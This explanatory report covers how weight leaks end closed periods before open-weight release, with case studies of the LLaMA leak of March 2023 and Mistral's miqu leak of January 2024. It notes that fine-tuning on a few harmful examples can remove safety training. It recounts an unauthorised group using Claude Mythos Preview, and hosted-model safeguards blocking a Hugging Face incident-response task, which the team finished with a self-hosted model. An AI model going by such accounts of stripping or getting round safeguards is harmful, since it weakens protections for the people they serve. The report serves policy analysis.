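# How weight leaks cut short closed periods before open-weight release

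## Closed periods before open-weight release, and what counts as a leak

An open-weight release is the publication of a trained AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. Some developers publish the weights on the day they announce a model. Others hold them back for days or months to test the model and to give people who defend computer systems time to prepare for it. A closed period is the time during which a developer intends to keep the weights from the public. In a weight leak, the weights become publicly downloadable without the developer's consent, which ends the closed period even if the testing and preparation are unfinished.

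A model's weights are nearly the whole model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review by over 100 experts, describes them as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying its weights costs almost nothing, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

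When someone uses a hosted model, their request goes over the internet to the developer's servers, which run the model and send back only the answer. The developer can therefore still update the safety filters, revoke a user's access, monitor patterns of use, or shut the system down, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. The developer can do none of this with a copy on somebody else's machine. Whoever holds the copy can switch off any filter that comes with it and can fine-tune the model, or train it further on chosen examples, until it stops refusing harmful requests. A small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

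A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are published. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model's page, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual misusers, but anyone more determined can look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere. A developer can also release a corrected version, but it reaches only those who choose to install it. All of this applies equally to leaked weights.

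### Why developers wait, and who pays for it

In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills, for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company wanted time to test and strengthen its safety controls, and meanwhile let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. It also acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after publication. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, report that the company released the weights once the evaluations were complete.

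Developers have to test a model before releasing its weights because they cannot dependably fix a fault afterwards. The most important version to test is the one an attacker could make from the weights. When the American company Thinking Machines assessed its Inkling models, it fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests and measured what they could do. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* also supports opening in stages because monitored public use can reveal patterns of misuse while the developer can still respond.

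The other main purpose of a closed period is to give defenders a head start with a model before attackers can use it or an equal one. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) explains why defenders need one. To close a security hole, a defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it, and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and build something that exploits it. If both sides get a better model on the same day, both may work faster, but the attacker still has fewer steps to complete. Security researchers have long dealt with this by keeping a newly found flaw private, usually for 90 days, while the vendor fixes it. Early access to an AI model can also give defenders time to fix flaws. Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before any public release of that model.

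When a model leaks, defenders lose whatever remained of their head start. Testing can continue, but the developer can no longer use the results to change the leaked version, which may lack safeguards it was still adding.

Even when nothing leaks, a closed period keeps researchers from studying the weights, small firms and speakers of minority languages from adapting the model, and hospitals or banks that must keep their data in-house from running it there. Security teams can lose out too. In July 2026 Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, was investigating an intrusion into its own systems and wanted AI help with more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recounts that the safeguards on commercial hosted models blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team finished the job with GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai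 model whose weights it could run itself. The obstacle was the safeguards rather than a delayed release, so the episode does not measure the harm done by a closed period, but it does show how useful having the weights can be to a defender who needs to act quickly. Such cases lead Commey to a more general worry that well-funded attackers may get around a restriction sooner than ordinary defenders do, so that it mostly delays the defenders.

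### Five events that go by the name of "leak"

People use the word loosely, and the differences matter for what a developer can do next.

| Event | What happens | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight leak | The weights become publicly downloadable without the developer's consent | No |
| Weight theft | An outsider or insider takes the weights for private use, possibly without anyone noticing | Hardly ever, since nobody can show that the last copy is gone |
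| Access breach | Someone uses a hosted model without authorisation while the weights stay where they are | Yes, by cutting off the access |
| Premature release | Someone entitled to publish the weights does so too early | Only if nobody has downloaded them yet |
| Arrival of a substitute | Another model, obtained by any route, is good enough for the use in question | No |

Claude Mythos Preview is an example of a hosted model whose unauthorised use was described as a leak. Anthropic had opened the model only to selected organisations, but in April 2026 it emerged that a private online group had also been using it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group had guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices. Fortune (2026) wrote that the model "was leaked", but the group had used it on hosted infrastructure. Anthropic said in a statement reported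 by The Next Web that it had no evidence the access went beyond one vendor's environment. It then revoked the group's access, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from Cal-CSIC, California's state cybersecurity centre. Revocation stops intruders from using a hosted model, although they keep what they have already learned, but a developer cannot revoke access to leaked weights.

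Theft is harder to establish. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. An intrusion at Fireworks AI, an American company that hosts models for customers, came close the following autumn. The company confirmed in November 2026 that intruders had accessed incomplete weights belonging to some customers, as 林 (2026) reported in *警惕AI資安風險* ("Beware of AI security risks"). It had found misuse of its internal credentials on 6 October and at first detected no unauthorised access to customers' models. On 24 October, attackers entered one of its development machines through a breach at a cloud provider the day before. Reaching stored weights is more serious than an access breach, but it was theft only if someone took a usable set, and the confirmed facts do not establish whether anyone did.

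A premature release differs from a leak only in who releases the weights. If an employee with the right to publish uploads the files a week early, that is a mistake rather than a break-in, and the developer had planned to publish them anyway. The effect on defenders is much the same as in a leak, because they lose the time they were counting on.

A closed period can stop being useful without a lapse by anyone if a substitute model becomes available. The substitute may be a rival's release, a stolen model, or a model trained on another model's answers (distillation). Commey stresses that a model may be a substitute for some tasks but not others. For example, it may be good enough at finding software flaws but unable to carry out an intrusion by itself. The UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models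 released four to seven months earlier. That gap is between release dates, and a particular attacker may get an equivalent model earlier or later than that. Still, a developer who plans to wait a year should probably expect a substitute before the year ends.

### When a closed period is really over

A closed period can end in three senses: one unauthorised party has the weights, anyone can download them, or many people can run them. These events may happen far apart in time.

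A party that obtains the weights may never pass them on. A state agency, for example, has good reason to keep stolen weights to itself, and the developer may go on believing that the closed period is intact. Public download is the end point that a leak brings about, and it is the easiest to date, but not everyone who can download a model can run it. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, but the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the company's guidance, which Commey cites, recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models. By contrast, the smaller of the two gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in 2025 needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which many personal computers have.

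People who download a leaked model but can't run it may soon be able to, because someone may make a quantised copy, which stores each weight at lower precision and is therefore smaller and slightly worse. Tse and colleagues describe something similar for safeguards, where a skilled team removes them and posts the result for people who could never have done the work themselves. When a closed period stops giving protection depends on the attacker. It fails against a foreign intelligence service at the first theft, but if the model is big enough, it may still give some protection against the much larger number of opportunists for a while after the files are public.

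### Who holds copies

Some developers keep sole custody of the weights, storing them only on servers they control or rent and letting users reach the model through an interface. Others share copies with researchers, customers or hosting partners. Each recipient adds more people who could post the files and more machines that an intruder could break into.

Some of the work that a closed period is meant to allow is harder when only the developer holds the weights. Most defenders looking for flaws in their software need only a hosted model. Auditors who want to know what an attacker could do by altering the weights need much deeper access, and Tse and colleagues hold that an audit of an open-weight system requires full access to the weights and the model's internal states. A developer can sometimes provide this access without sending out the files. On Thinking Machines' Tinker service, for example,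 customers fine-tune models that stay with the company, which can monitor the work and revoke access. This is enough for many tests, though not for every kind of research, and it takes the developer more effort than handing over a copy.

The leak rate is the monthly chance that a leak ends an ongoing closed period. We have no reason to expect all developers to have the same rate, and custody of the weights is an obvious way to group them.

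### Planned end dates and open-ended restrictions

GLM-5.3 had a short closed period of planned length. Kimi K3's was also short, with the weights released eleven days after the hosted model. GPT-2, an early case of staged release, took much longer. OpenAI announced it in 2019 and published the largest version 264 days later. Developers can also tie the release to a condition instead of a date. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines promised the weights of Inkling-Small "after testing" when it previewed the model in July 2026. The company has since published them.

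Other restrictions have no planned end. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary hold with the permanent restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organisations register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Even a developer that favours openness may keep a model closed indefinitely. Thinking Machines writes that its stages do not automatically end in a release.

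Several of the best-known leaks, including those of Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and Mistral's miqu in January 2024, broke open-ended restrictions, so they are a limited guide for a developer planning a two-week wait. A leak during a dated period brings the release forward by at most the days remaining, while a leak under an open-ended restriction defeats the whole restriction. Weights kept secret for years are also exposed to leaks for longer. People may also have less motive to leak weights they expect to be released within days. That last point is a guess, but if it is right, leak rates from the famous cases will overstate the risk to a short delay with a public end date.

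### What each kind of evidence can establish

Case reports, mostly journalism and developers' statements, can show how a copy got out and how fast it spread, but not how often leaks happen, because a closed period that ends on schedule rarely makes the news. A count that includes those uneventful periods can give a rate, but only for leaks that somebody noticed. Security assessments estimate what an attacker of a given skill could steal despite a given set of defences, but not how many such attackers will try. Experiments can test whether a fingerprint, a hidden mark that shows which recipient was given a copy, survives attempts to remove it, but cannot easily test whether the mark would have discouraged that recipient from leaking. Mathematical models work out what follows from an assumed leak rate or patching speed, so their results depend on the accuracy of those assumptions. Commey, who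 built one such model, treats its inputs as illustrative and names six quantities that remain unmeasured, including the time a sophisticated attacker needs to obtain a substitute.

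## The LLaMA leak of March 2023

Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody put the weights online for anyone to download. It was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. One of the people who then spread the files left a detailed account of how he did it.

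The models came in sizes of 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented them as a way for researchers without huge computing budgets to study problems such as bias and misinformation in language models. The licence ruled out commercial use. Meta would decide case by case who received copies of the weights, and it invited applications from academics, people in government and civil society organisations, and industrial research laboratories. It set no date for releasing the weights to everyone else and did not promise to do so.

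Meta said it restricted access partly to prevent misuse, but it was also wary after an earlier open release had gone badly. In November 2022 it had released Galactica, a model trained on scientific texts, which produced fluent nonsense and cited research papers that did not exist. Meta shut down the public demo after three days of criticism. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) reports that when people asked why LLaMA was not open to all, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, pointed to the "vitriol" of the previous time. Nothing in Meta's announcement suggests that defenders were using the closed period to prepare, as Z.ai's security partners did with GLM-5.3. The leak therefore broke a restriction on access but did not cut short any announced preparation.

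### The torrent and the mirror

Applicants filled in an online form, and Meta sent those it approved a link to download the weights. Once the files were on a recipient's machine, Meta could neither see nor stop further copying. The licence discouraged recipients from sharing the weights, and so perhaps did the thought that Meta could trace each link to the person who received it.

Reports differ by a day on when the leak began. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates it to Thursday 2 March, at about 9:45 pm Indian time, when a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent in a chatbot thread on the anonymous message board 4chan. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* date it to Friday 3 March. By then, the restriction had lasted six or seven days.

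A torrent lets people share files without a central server. Each person who downloads the files can also pass pieces of them to others, so the files stay available as long as anyone keeps a complete set online. Somebody soon proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own LLaMA page on the code-sharing site GitHub, on the pretext of saving the company bandwidth. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer who could compare the leaked files with the version Meta distributed, told The Verge that they matched.

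Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who goes by shawwn on GitHub, published the answers he gave The Verge on 6 March. He had started downloading the torrent, but it was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived. One of them contained a working download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had apparently included it by accident. Presser used it to download the weights directly from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes per second and was experimenting with the model within about half an hour.

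He then told everyone about the link. Meta shut it off within two hours, at around two in the morning Presser's time. Presser left a party to copy the model, and about 90 minutes later he had a full copy on Cloudflare R2, a storage service that does not charge for outgoing data. He explained that on most services, the fees for large numbers of people downloading a model this size would have run to thousands of dollars. The whole set was 219 gigabytes, according to the notes to *llama-dl*, the download script he had put on GitHub. An ordinary rented server in Chicago could download it in under two hours.

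Meta could close the link because it pointed to a server under Meta's control. It did so quickly, and the closure took effect at once. But the torrent had been up the whole time, so the closure mostly just slowed downloads, and Presser's mirror soon made them fast again. Presser assumed that thousands of people used the mirror, but he was guessing from the attention his announcement got (more than 140,000 views by then). No one has published a count of downloads.

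### Could Meta tell who did it?

Presser thought the leaker was someone Meta had approved, not a Meta employee, and that Meta could identify them by finding the link from the torrent in its list of links. Analytics India Magazine described the identifier as a code Meta had put there to catch leakers, and reported that several days later Meta had taken no visible action. Presser's account, that the identifier was just the leaker's personal download link, seems more reliable because he had found the link and used it. Meta declined to answer The Verge's questions about where the leak came from.

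A link of this kind is weak evidence. It shows which recipient's files ended up in the torrent, but a colleague or an intruder could have taken them from that recipient's machine. It was also in a separate file, which a more careful leaker would have deleted before posting. A fingerprint in the weights would be harder to remove, and a later section covers experiments on such fingerprints. If recipients knew that Meta could trace the links, the leaker either was not deterred or did not think of it.

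### Takedowns

Users uploaded copies to Hugging Face within a day or so of the torrent. On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face to remove the copies, and it complied. Vice reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also warned users not to upload the weights.

Two weeks later, in Meta's notice to GitHub (2023), dated 20 March, a company acting for Meta demanded the removal of *llama-dl* on copyright grounds. It added that most of the project's forks, the copies made by other users, infringed in the same way. Because GitHub extends such a complaint to every copy when there are more than a hundred, it disabled a network of 403 repositories, including the original.

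The 403 copies were of a short script for downloading the weights, not the model itself. GitHub could not remove the weights from Presser's mirror, the torrent, or the machines of everyone who had downloaded them during the previous two and a half weeks. Presser had already written in his notes that the torrent "isn't going anywhere".

The GitHub takedown did not last either. Presser contested it, arguing that copyright did not cover the material. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the site waits 10 to 14 days after a user contests a takedown, then restores the content unless the copyright owner goes to court. GitHub restored the project, and Meta appears to have taken no further legal action, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*. So the case never tested whether a developer can claim copyright in model weights, which matters to any company that wants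 to rely on takedowns.

The takedowns and the licence largely affected people who were not the main worry. Stanford researchers fine-tuned LLaMA into Alpaca, which was better at following instructions, but held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasted these cautious researchers with bad actors, who would use the leaked files anyway. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, similarly told CyberScoop that LLaMA had ended up "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it.

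### How many people could have leaked it

A single recipient was enough to leak the LLaMA weights. Knowing how many people had received them would help, because a leak from fifty people would be much more alarming than one from five thousand.

The number of people with approved copies of LLaMA on 3 March remains unknown, but it could plausibly be in the hundreds or the low thousands. More people than that could reach the copies, since research groups share machines. Meta has given only a rough indication of the upper limit. Announcing LLaMA's successor in July 2023, Meta (2023) mentioned more than 100,000 requests for access to the first version, but did not say how many it had approved. The requests also cover nearly five months, most of that time after the leak. If they had arrived evenly over the 144 days from LLaMA's announcement, about 4,900 would have come in during the first week,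 but they surely did not arrive evenly, and Meta would have needed time to vet them. Two US senators asked the company in June 2023 how many researchers it had approved and how it had chosen them, but no public answer has come to light.

The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of recipients. If each of *n* recipients independently has the same small chance *p* of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, a hundred recipients give a chance of about 10%, a thousand give 63%, and five thousand give more than 99%. Nobody has measured *p*, and real recipients differ (a government laboratory has more to lose than an anonymous hobbyist with a university address). Still, vetting has to become much stricter as the list grows to keep the total risk the same. If Meta had approved thousands of people, a leak would not show that its vetting was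 especially poor.

### From download to use

For the first few days, many people with the weights could do little with them. The largest model normally needed eight A100s, which are expensive data-centre chips. Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit research laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that hardware would be the main constraint. LLaMA also had not been trained to hold a conversation, and only continued whatever text a user typed.

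Some users thought the model was bad. Presser, who was outside Meta, traced this to the sample code that Meta supplied with it. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the surrounding code decides how to choose among them. Meta's code had no penalty for repetition, so the model tended to repeat itself, and Presser thought the settings also made its word choices too random. Within days, he had changed the settings and found the output close to that of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model.

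Users overcame the hardware limits almost as fast. The 65-billion-parameter model takes up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Quantised to one byte per parameter, it fits on a single A100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and by 5 March a user reported running such a copy on a rented chip for $1.50 an hour. Others got the smallest model working on a gaming graphics card and on an ordinary desktop processor. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software for running LLaMA on everyday computers. *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (Willison, 2023), published on 11 March, compared the result to the burst of activity after an image generator became freely available the year before. On 12 March, somebody got LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card.

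Many people could run some version of LLaMA only about a week after it became available for anyone to download. Most people couldn't run the largest model until later. But the size of a model's files probably gives its developer little protection after a leak, at least for models as small as these. Llama.cpp has outlasted the model it was written for, and its developers were still updating it in November 2026.

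How much of this depended on the leak is less clear. Some of the best-known derivatives may not have depended on the torrent at all. Researchers with approved copies could also have written the same software without the leak, but they would have had far fewer users.

### What harm followed

The cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish expected "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom The Verge quoted the same week, were doubtful. They said people had been predicting a wave of malicious use of language models for some time, but there did not seem to be any documented cases. They were talking about language models in general, and it was too early to know whether LLaMA would be misused.

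The examples from the next few months were rather mild. One programmer used the 13-billion-parameter model to build a chatbot nicknamed BasedGPT, which users prompted into hate speech. He noted that he had downloaded the model legitimately, so the closed period had not prevented this misuse. People also used LLaMA to write dating profiles and automate conversations on Tinder. Stanford took down its public demonstration of Alpaca soon after launch because it gave false and troubling answers, a problem of unreliability more than misuse. In November 2024, Reuters reported that the Chinese army had built military applications on an early version of Llama. Goldman mentions the report but does not say which version, and Meta had openly released several by then.

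None of this is good evidence for or against serious harm from the leak. The developer has no logs from leaked copies to search for fraud, and a phishing email does not show which model wrote it. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company was helping to build an open copy of LLaMA's training data, gave a better reason to think the harm was small. He told VentureBeat that spammers already had much cheaper ways to produce messages.

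Even if the closed period had held, its effect would have been limited. By June 2023 a research institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had published Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model. Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, considered it even better than LLaMA and thought that LLaMA's release had made little difference to the spread of such models. If Falcon was an adequate substitute, an unbroken restriction on LLaMA would have kept comparable weights from the public for only about three months more. This estimate is rough because Falcon's size made it harder to run at home than the small LLaMA models, and because the excitement over LLaMA may have encouraged others to publish.

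The record of harm from the leak is weak evidence about what would happen with a stronger model, because LLaMA was about as good as GPT-3, which people could already use through OpenAI's service. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried at the time that as copies of poorly understood models multiplied, somebody would be more likely to find a dangerous ability in one. No one is known to have found such an ability in LLaMA.

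### Did the leak bring about Llama 2?

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, about four and a half months after the torrent appeared. This time the weights were free for research and commercial use, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. The leak may have forced Meta to make this change, but the timing alone does not prove it.

LeCun's recollections partly support this. He told Goldman that the demand for the leaked model surprised Meta's leaders. People wrote to him, the chief technology officer and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, urging them to open the model, and some thought it could create a whole industry. These messages led to weekly calls in which the leaders debated whether to open the next version. Some executives objected that it is hard to charge for a product once people are used to having it free, and that Meta could face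 legal trouble if someone used the model for hacking. Zuckerberg listened to all sides and decided to open the next version.

But several people at Meta had wanted openness long before the leak, and their reasons did not depend on it. LeCun recalled that his first question to Zuckerberg, who was recruiting him in 2013, was whether the company would publish its work. Meta's Galactica model had also been open. Meta was behind its rivals in generative AI, and LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who ran its fundamental research group, believed that outside developers would help it catch up faster and more cheaply.

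Meta's statements at the time are consistent with a company already leaning toward openness. Days after the torrent appeared, Meta defended its approach to sharing and said it would not give up its open research practices, according to Guzman (2023), *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I. research*. In June, Zuckerberg argued that models like these were still too limited for openness to be very dangerous, according to The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI*. When Meta announced Llama 2 in July, it cited the "huge demand" from researchers and did not mention the leak.

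The leak most likely strengthened a case that influential people at Meta were already making. It showed the doubters what outside developers would do with the weights, and it probably hastened the decision. It is impossible to know whether Llama 2 would have stayed closed without it. The main account comes from LeCun, who was on the winning side and was speaking more than a year later, and Meta had good reason to leave an embarrassing leak out of its own announcement.

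In the months before it released Llama 2, Meta also tuned versions of the model for conversation, red-teamed them with the help of outside testers, and prepared an acceptable use policy. Llama 2 drew more than 150,000 download requests in its first week, according to Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023). The first LLaMA had taken almost five months to attract over 100,000 requests for access. The leak had therefore not satisfied demand, and many people evidently preferred a copy they could use legally.

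### The argument over blame

On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Zuckerberg about the "leak", a word they put in quotation marks. They considered it regrettable but predictable, arguing that Meta had put few protections around the release and "should have known" that the model would spread widely. They found no sign that Meta had seriously assessed the risk beforehand. They also complained that LLaMA would readily write a note begging for money in the voice of someone's son, which ChatGPT refused to do.

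In their letter, the senators accepted that researchers with the full model can do work that a closed system does not readily allow, and that too much central control could entrench the biggest companies. They asked whether Meta had considered other ways of working with researchers, such as letting them use the model through an interface or in a restricted environment that Meta provided. Either option would have left Meta as the only holder of the weights.

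Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter to VentureBeat, but at a company meeting that week he restated Meta's commitment to open science. Meta's closest thing to a reply on the substance was its March statement, in which it acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and maintained that its way of releasing the model balanced responsibility with openness. Meta also said it had shared LLaMA in the same way as its earlier language models.

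Others defended Meta more fully. Manning accepted that people could use LLaMA for disinformation or spam, but he judged the risk acceptable because the models were smaller and less capable than the best closed ones. He also thought it was often better to regulate how people use a technology than whether they can have it. Prakash said restricting language models was like restricting programming languages because some people write malicious programs. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, saw the letter as an attempt to intimidate developers of open models without passing a law.

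These replies mostly address the charge that the spread of LLaMA was dangerous. They do little to answer the senators' stronger charge, that Meta should have seen it coming. Meta sent complete copies to an unknown but probably large number of people, and nothing technical prevented any of them from passing the files on. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, later said that the attempt to keep the model closed "felt a bit like Swiss cheese". Meta had little reason to require approval unless it thought a public release could do harm, and in that case the approval process was too weak.

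Keeping the weights on its own servers would have been safer, but researchers would have lost some of the freedom Meta was offering them to take the model apart and retrain it with their own tools. Biderman pointed out that honest researchers also lose out when someone abuses a good-faith attempt to share a model, because companies become less willing to share the next one.

### What one leak can establish

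The LLaMA leak shows that a restriction based on vetting and a licence can fail within a week, and that even a quick response by the developer may come too late to matter. We cannot estimate from this one case how often such restrictions fail. If Meta had shared earlier models in the same way, and Vice was right that this was the first such leak, then those earlier models had not leaked, and any estimate of the leak rate has to include them. Meta also never gave recipients a date by which the weights would be public, so we cannot tell whether the leaker would have waited for one.

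## The leak of Mistral's miqu model in January 2024

On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face without explaining where it came from. The same day, somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan, where the LLaMA torrent had appeared eleven months earlier. On 31 January Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral AI, confirmed that the model was Mistral's and that a customer's employee had leaked it. The leak happened even though Mistral had given the model only to a few businesses it was working with, whereas Meta had sent LLaMA to researchers it barely knew.

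### Tracing the model to Mistral

Users had guessed the source before Mensch commented. According to the Hugging Face entry, the model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. VentureBeat quoted Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, who wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Some suspected a publicity stunt, since Mistral had recently released its open-weight model Mixtral by posting a torrent.

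Mensch blamed the leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He described the files as a quantised and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. Many users thought the leaked model was an early version of Mistral Medium, a stronger model that Mistral offered only as a hosted service. The Hugging Face page for one derivative, *Senku 70B Full exl2 3.5bpw*, rightly qualifies that claim with "allegedly", since Mensch did not confirm it.

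The link to Llama 2 is much better established. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested it using only the models' weights. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, and their order is arbitrary, because shuffling them consistently leaves the output unchanged. If two models start training from different random weights, units in the same position have no particular reason to resemble each other. Zhu and colleagues paired the units of miqu and Llama 2 by similarity and found that the pairs followed the original order far too closely for chance. The probability of such a match between independently trained models was too small for their software to distinguish from zero. For two unrelated models of the same size and design, the test gave probabilities above 0.5. The result confirms that miqu was built from Llama 2, but it does not show who retrained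 or leaked it.

### Why a customer had the weights

Mistral planned from the start to give customers its weights. The company was founded in April 2023, and *See the pitch memo that raised €105m for four-week-old startup Mistral* (Smith and Lewin, 2023) reported on the document its founders had shown investors. In a copy posted later, *Mistral.AI Strategic Memo* (Mistral AI, 2024), the founders argued that businesses do not want to send sensitive data to a secret model on somebody else's servers. They promised that customers would always have access to the weights, including those of unpublished models. Integrators, which build software systems for large companies, would get full access to Mistral's best closed model.

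Mistral AI repeated the offer publicly in *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), saying it would supply proprietary models with weights and code for customers to run on their own premises or in a private cloud. It had little else to offer a large customer that autumn, because it was still working on hosted services. It opened the first of these in beta on 11 December, according to Mistral AI's *La Plateforme* (2023). Giving a business a copy of the larger model was therefore an obvious way to let it try the model before then.

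Mistral retrained Llama 2 because it was in a hurry. Training usually begins with random weights, and a model spends much of it learning the basics of language. Mistral instead started with the 70 billion weights that Meta had trained and published, and continued training them. Mensch said the work started as soon as the company had access to its entire computing cluster. According to the investor memo, Mistral planned to reserve 1,536 of Nvidia's H100 chips from September 2023. If the chips arrived on schedule, the retraining took less than four weeks. It cannot have taken much more than ten, because Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July and Mistral finished on 27 September.

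### Four months at most

Mensch said that pretraining, the long first stage of training, ended on the day Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B (27 September 2023). The leaked model could follow instructions, so Mistral presumably spent more time tuning it before giving it to customers.

It is unknown when they received it. The French bank BNP Paribas has written that one of its divisions began experimenting with Mistral's models in September 2023, so at least one large company was working with Mistral by then. The bank did not say which models it tried, and nothing links the bank to the leak.

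The upload came 123 days after pretraining ended, so customers' copies of the finished model stayed private for about four months at most. If Mistral sent them out in December, they stayed private for less than two months. The number of recipients is also uncertain. Mensch gave no figure, and he referred to "a few selected customers" but also said that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly". As with LLaMA, one leak is not enough to estimate a leak rate.

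Mistral is not known to have planned a public release of this model, so there is no known release date from which to count how many days early the leak came.

### What the quantised files lost

*miqu-1-70b*, the page posted by the uploader, miqudev, offered three versions of the model: 25.5 gigabytes at a nominal 2 bits per weight, 41.4 gigabytes at 4 bits, and 48.8 gigabytes at 5 bits. At the usual 16 bits, a model of this size takes about 138 gigabytes. The files were in the format used by llama.cpp, a program first written to run LLaMA on home computers. A hobbyist with two high-end gaming graphics cards could run the 4-bit version.

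Quantisation makes a model smaller by rounding its weights. In the simplest 4-bit scheme in *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026), software divides the weights into blocks of 32, stores one scale for each block, and replaces each weight with a whole number from −8 to 7. To run the model, the software multiplies each whole number by its block's scale.

If a block includes the weights 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and −0.04, and the scale is 0.1, dividing by the scale and rounding gives 7, −3, 1 and 0. Multiplying back gives 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0. Most of the weights are now off by up to half a step, or 0.05. A fifth bit doubles the number of steps, which roughly halves both their width and the typical error. The leaked files used a more elaborate version of this method, with smaller groups inside larger blocks, which loses less precision at the same file size.

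Nobody outside Mistral could measure exactly how much miqu had lost to quantization, because the full-precision original never became public. Kurt's tests on another model, Llama 3.1 8B, give some idea, since they include the same 4-bit and 5-bit formats as the leaked files.

| Precision | Average score on five benchmarks | Reduction in file size |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 69.47 | – |
| 5-bit, as in the largest miqu file | 69.36 | 64% |
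| 4-bit, as in the middle miqu file | 69.15 | 69% |
| Smallest 3-bit format | 65.49 | 77% |

The 4-bit and 5-bit versions lost a fraction of a point, small enough to be noise. The loss became obvious in the smallest 3-bit version, whose score on school mathematics problems fell from about 78 to 68. Kurt did not test the 2-bit format, but it probably does worse still. Miqu has almost nine times as many weights as Kurt's model, and larger models generally tolerate quantisation better, so the two bigger leaked files were probably close to the original in quality. Developers therefore have little reason to be reassured when only a quantised copy leaks.

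### What users made of it

Quantised files in this format are easy to run but awkward to train further, because most fine-tuning software expects 16-bit weights. Within three days, the user 152334H had converted the 5-bit file into the standard 16-bit format. Labonne called the result "unquantized", which is misleading because conversion cannot restore the precision lost in quantisation. In the example above, it would store −0.30 in a more precise format but could not recover the original −0.33. The converted model was bigger than the leaked file and no better, but people could now fine-tune it with ordinary software.

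By April 2025, 152334H's page on Hugging Face listed 25 fine-tuned versions and 50 "merges", models made by combining the model's weights with other weights. The page carried a licence forbidding merges without permission, but this was perhaps unlikely to deter people who had downloaded a leaked model.

Some of these merges were crude but popular attempts to make the model bigger. The recipe in Hugging Face's *miqu 1 103b GGUF* stacks three overlapping runs of 40 layers from miqu's 80, so the middle layers appear twice and the model grows to 103 billion parameters. The recipe in Hugging Face's *miquliz 120b GGUF* makes a 120-billion-parameter model by alternating groups of miqu's layers with layers from another 70-billion-parameter model. The merges required no help from Mistral and far less computing power than the original training.

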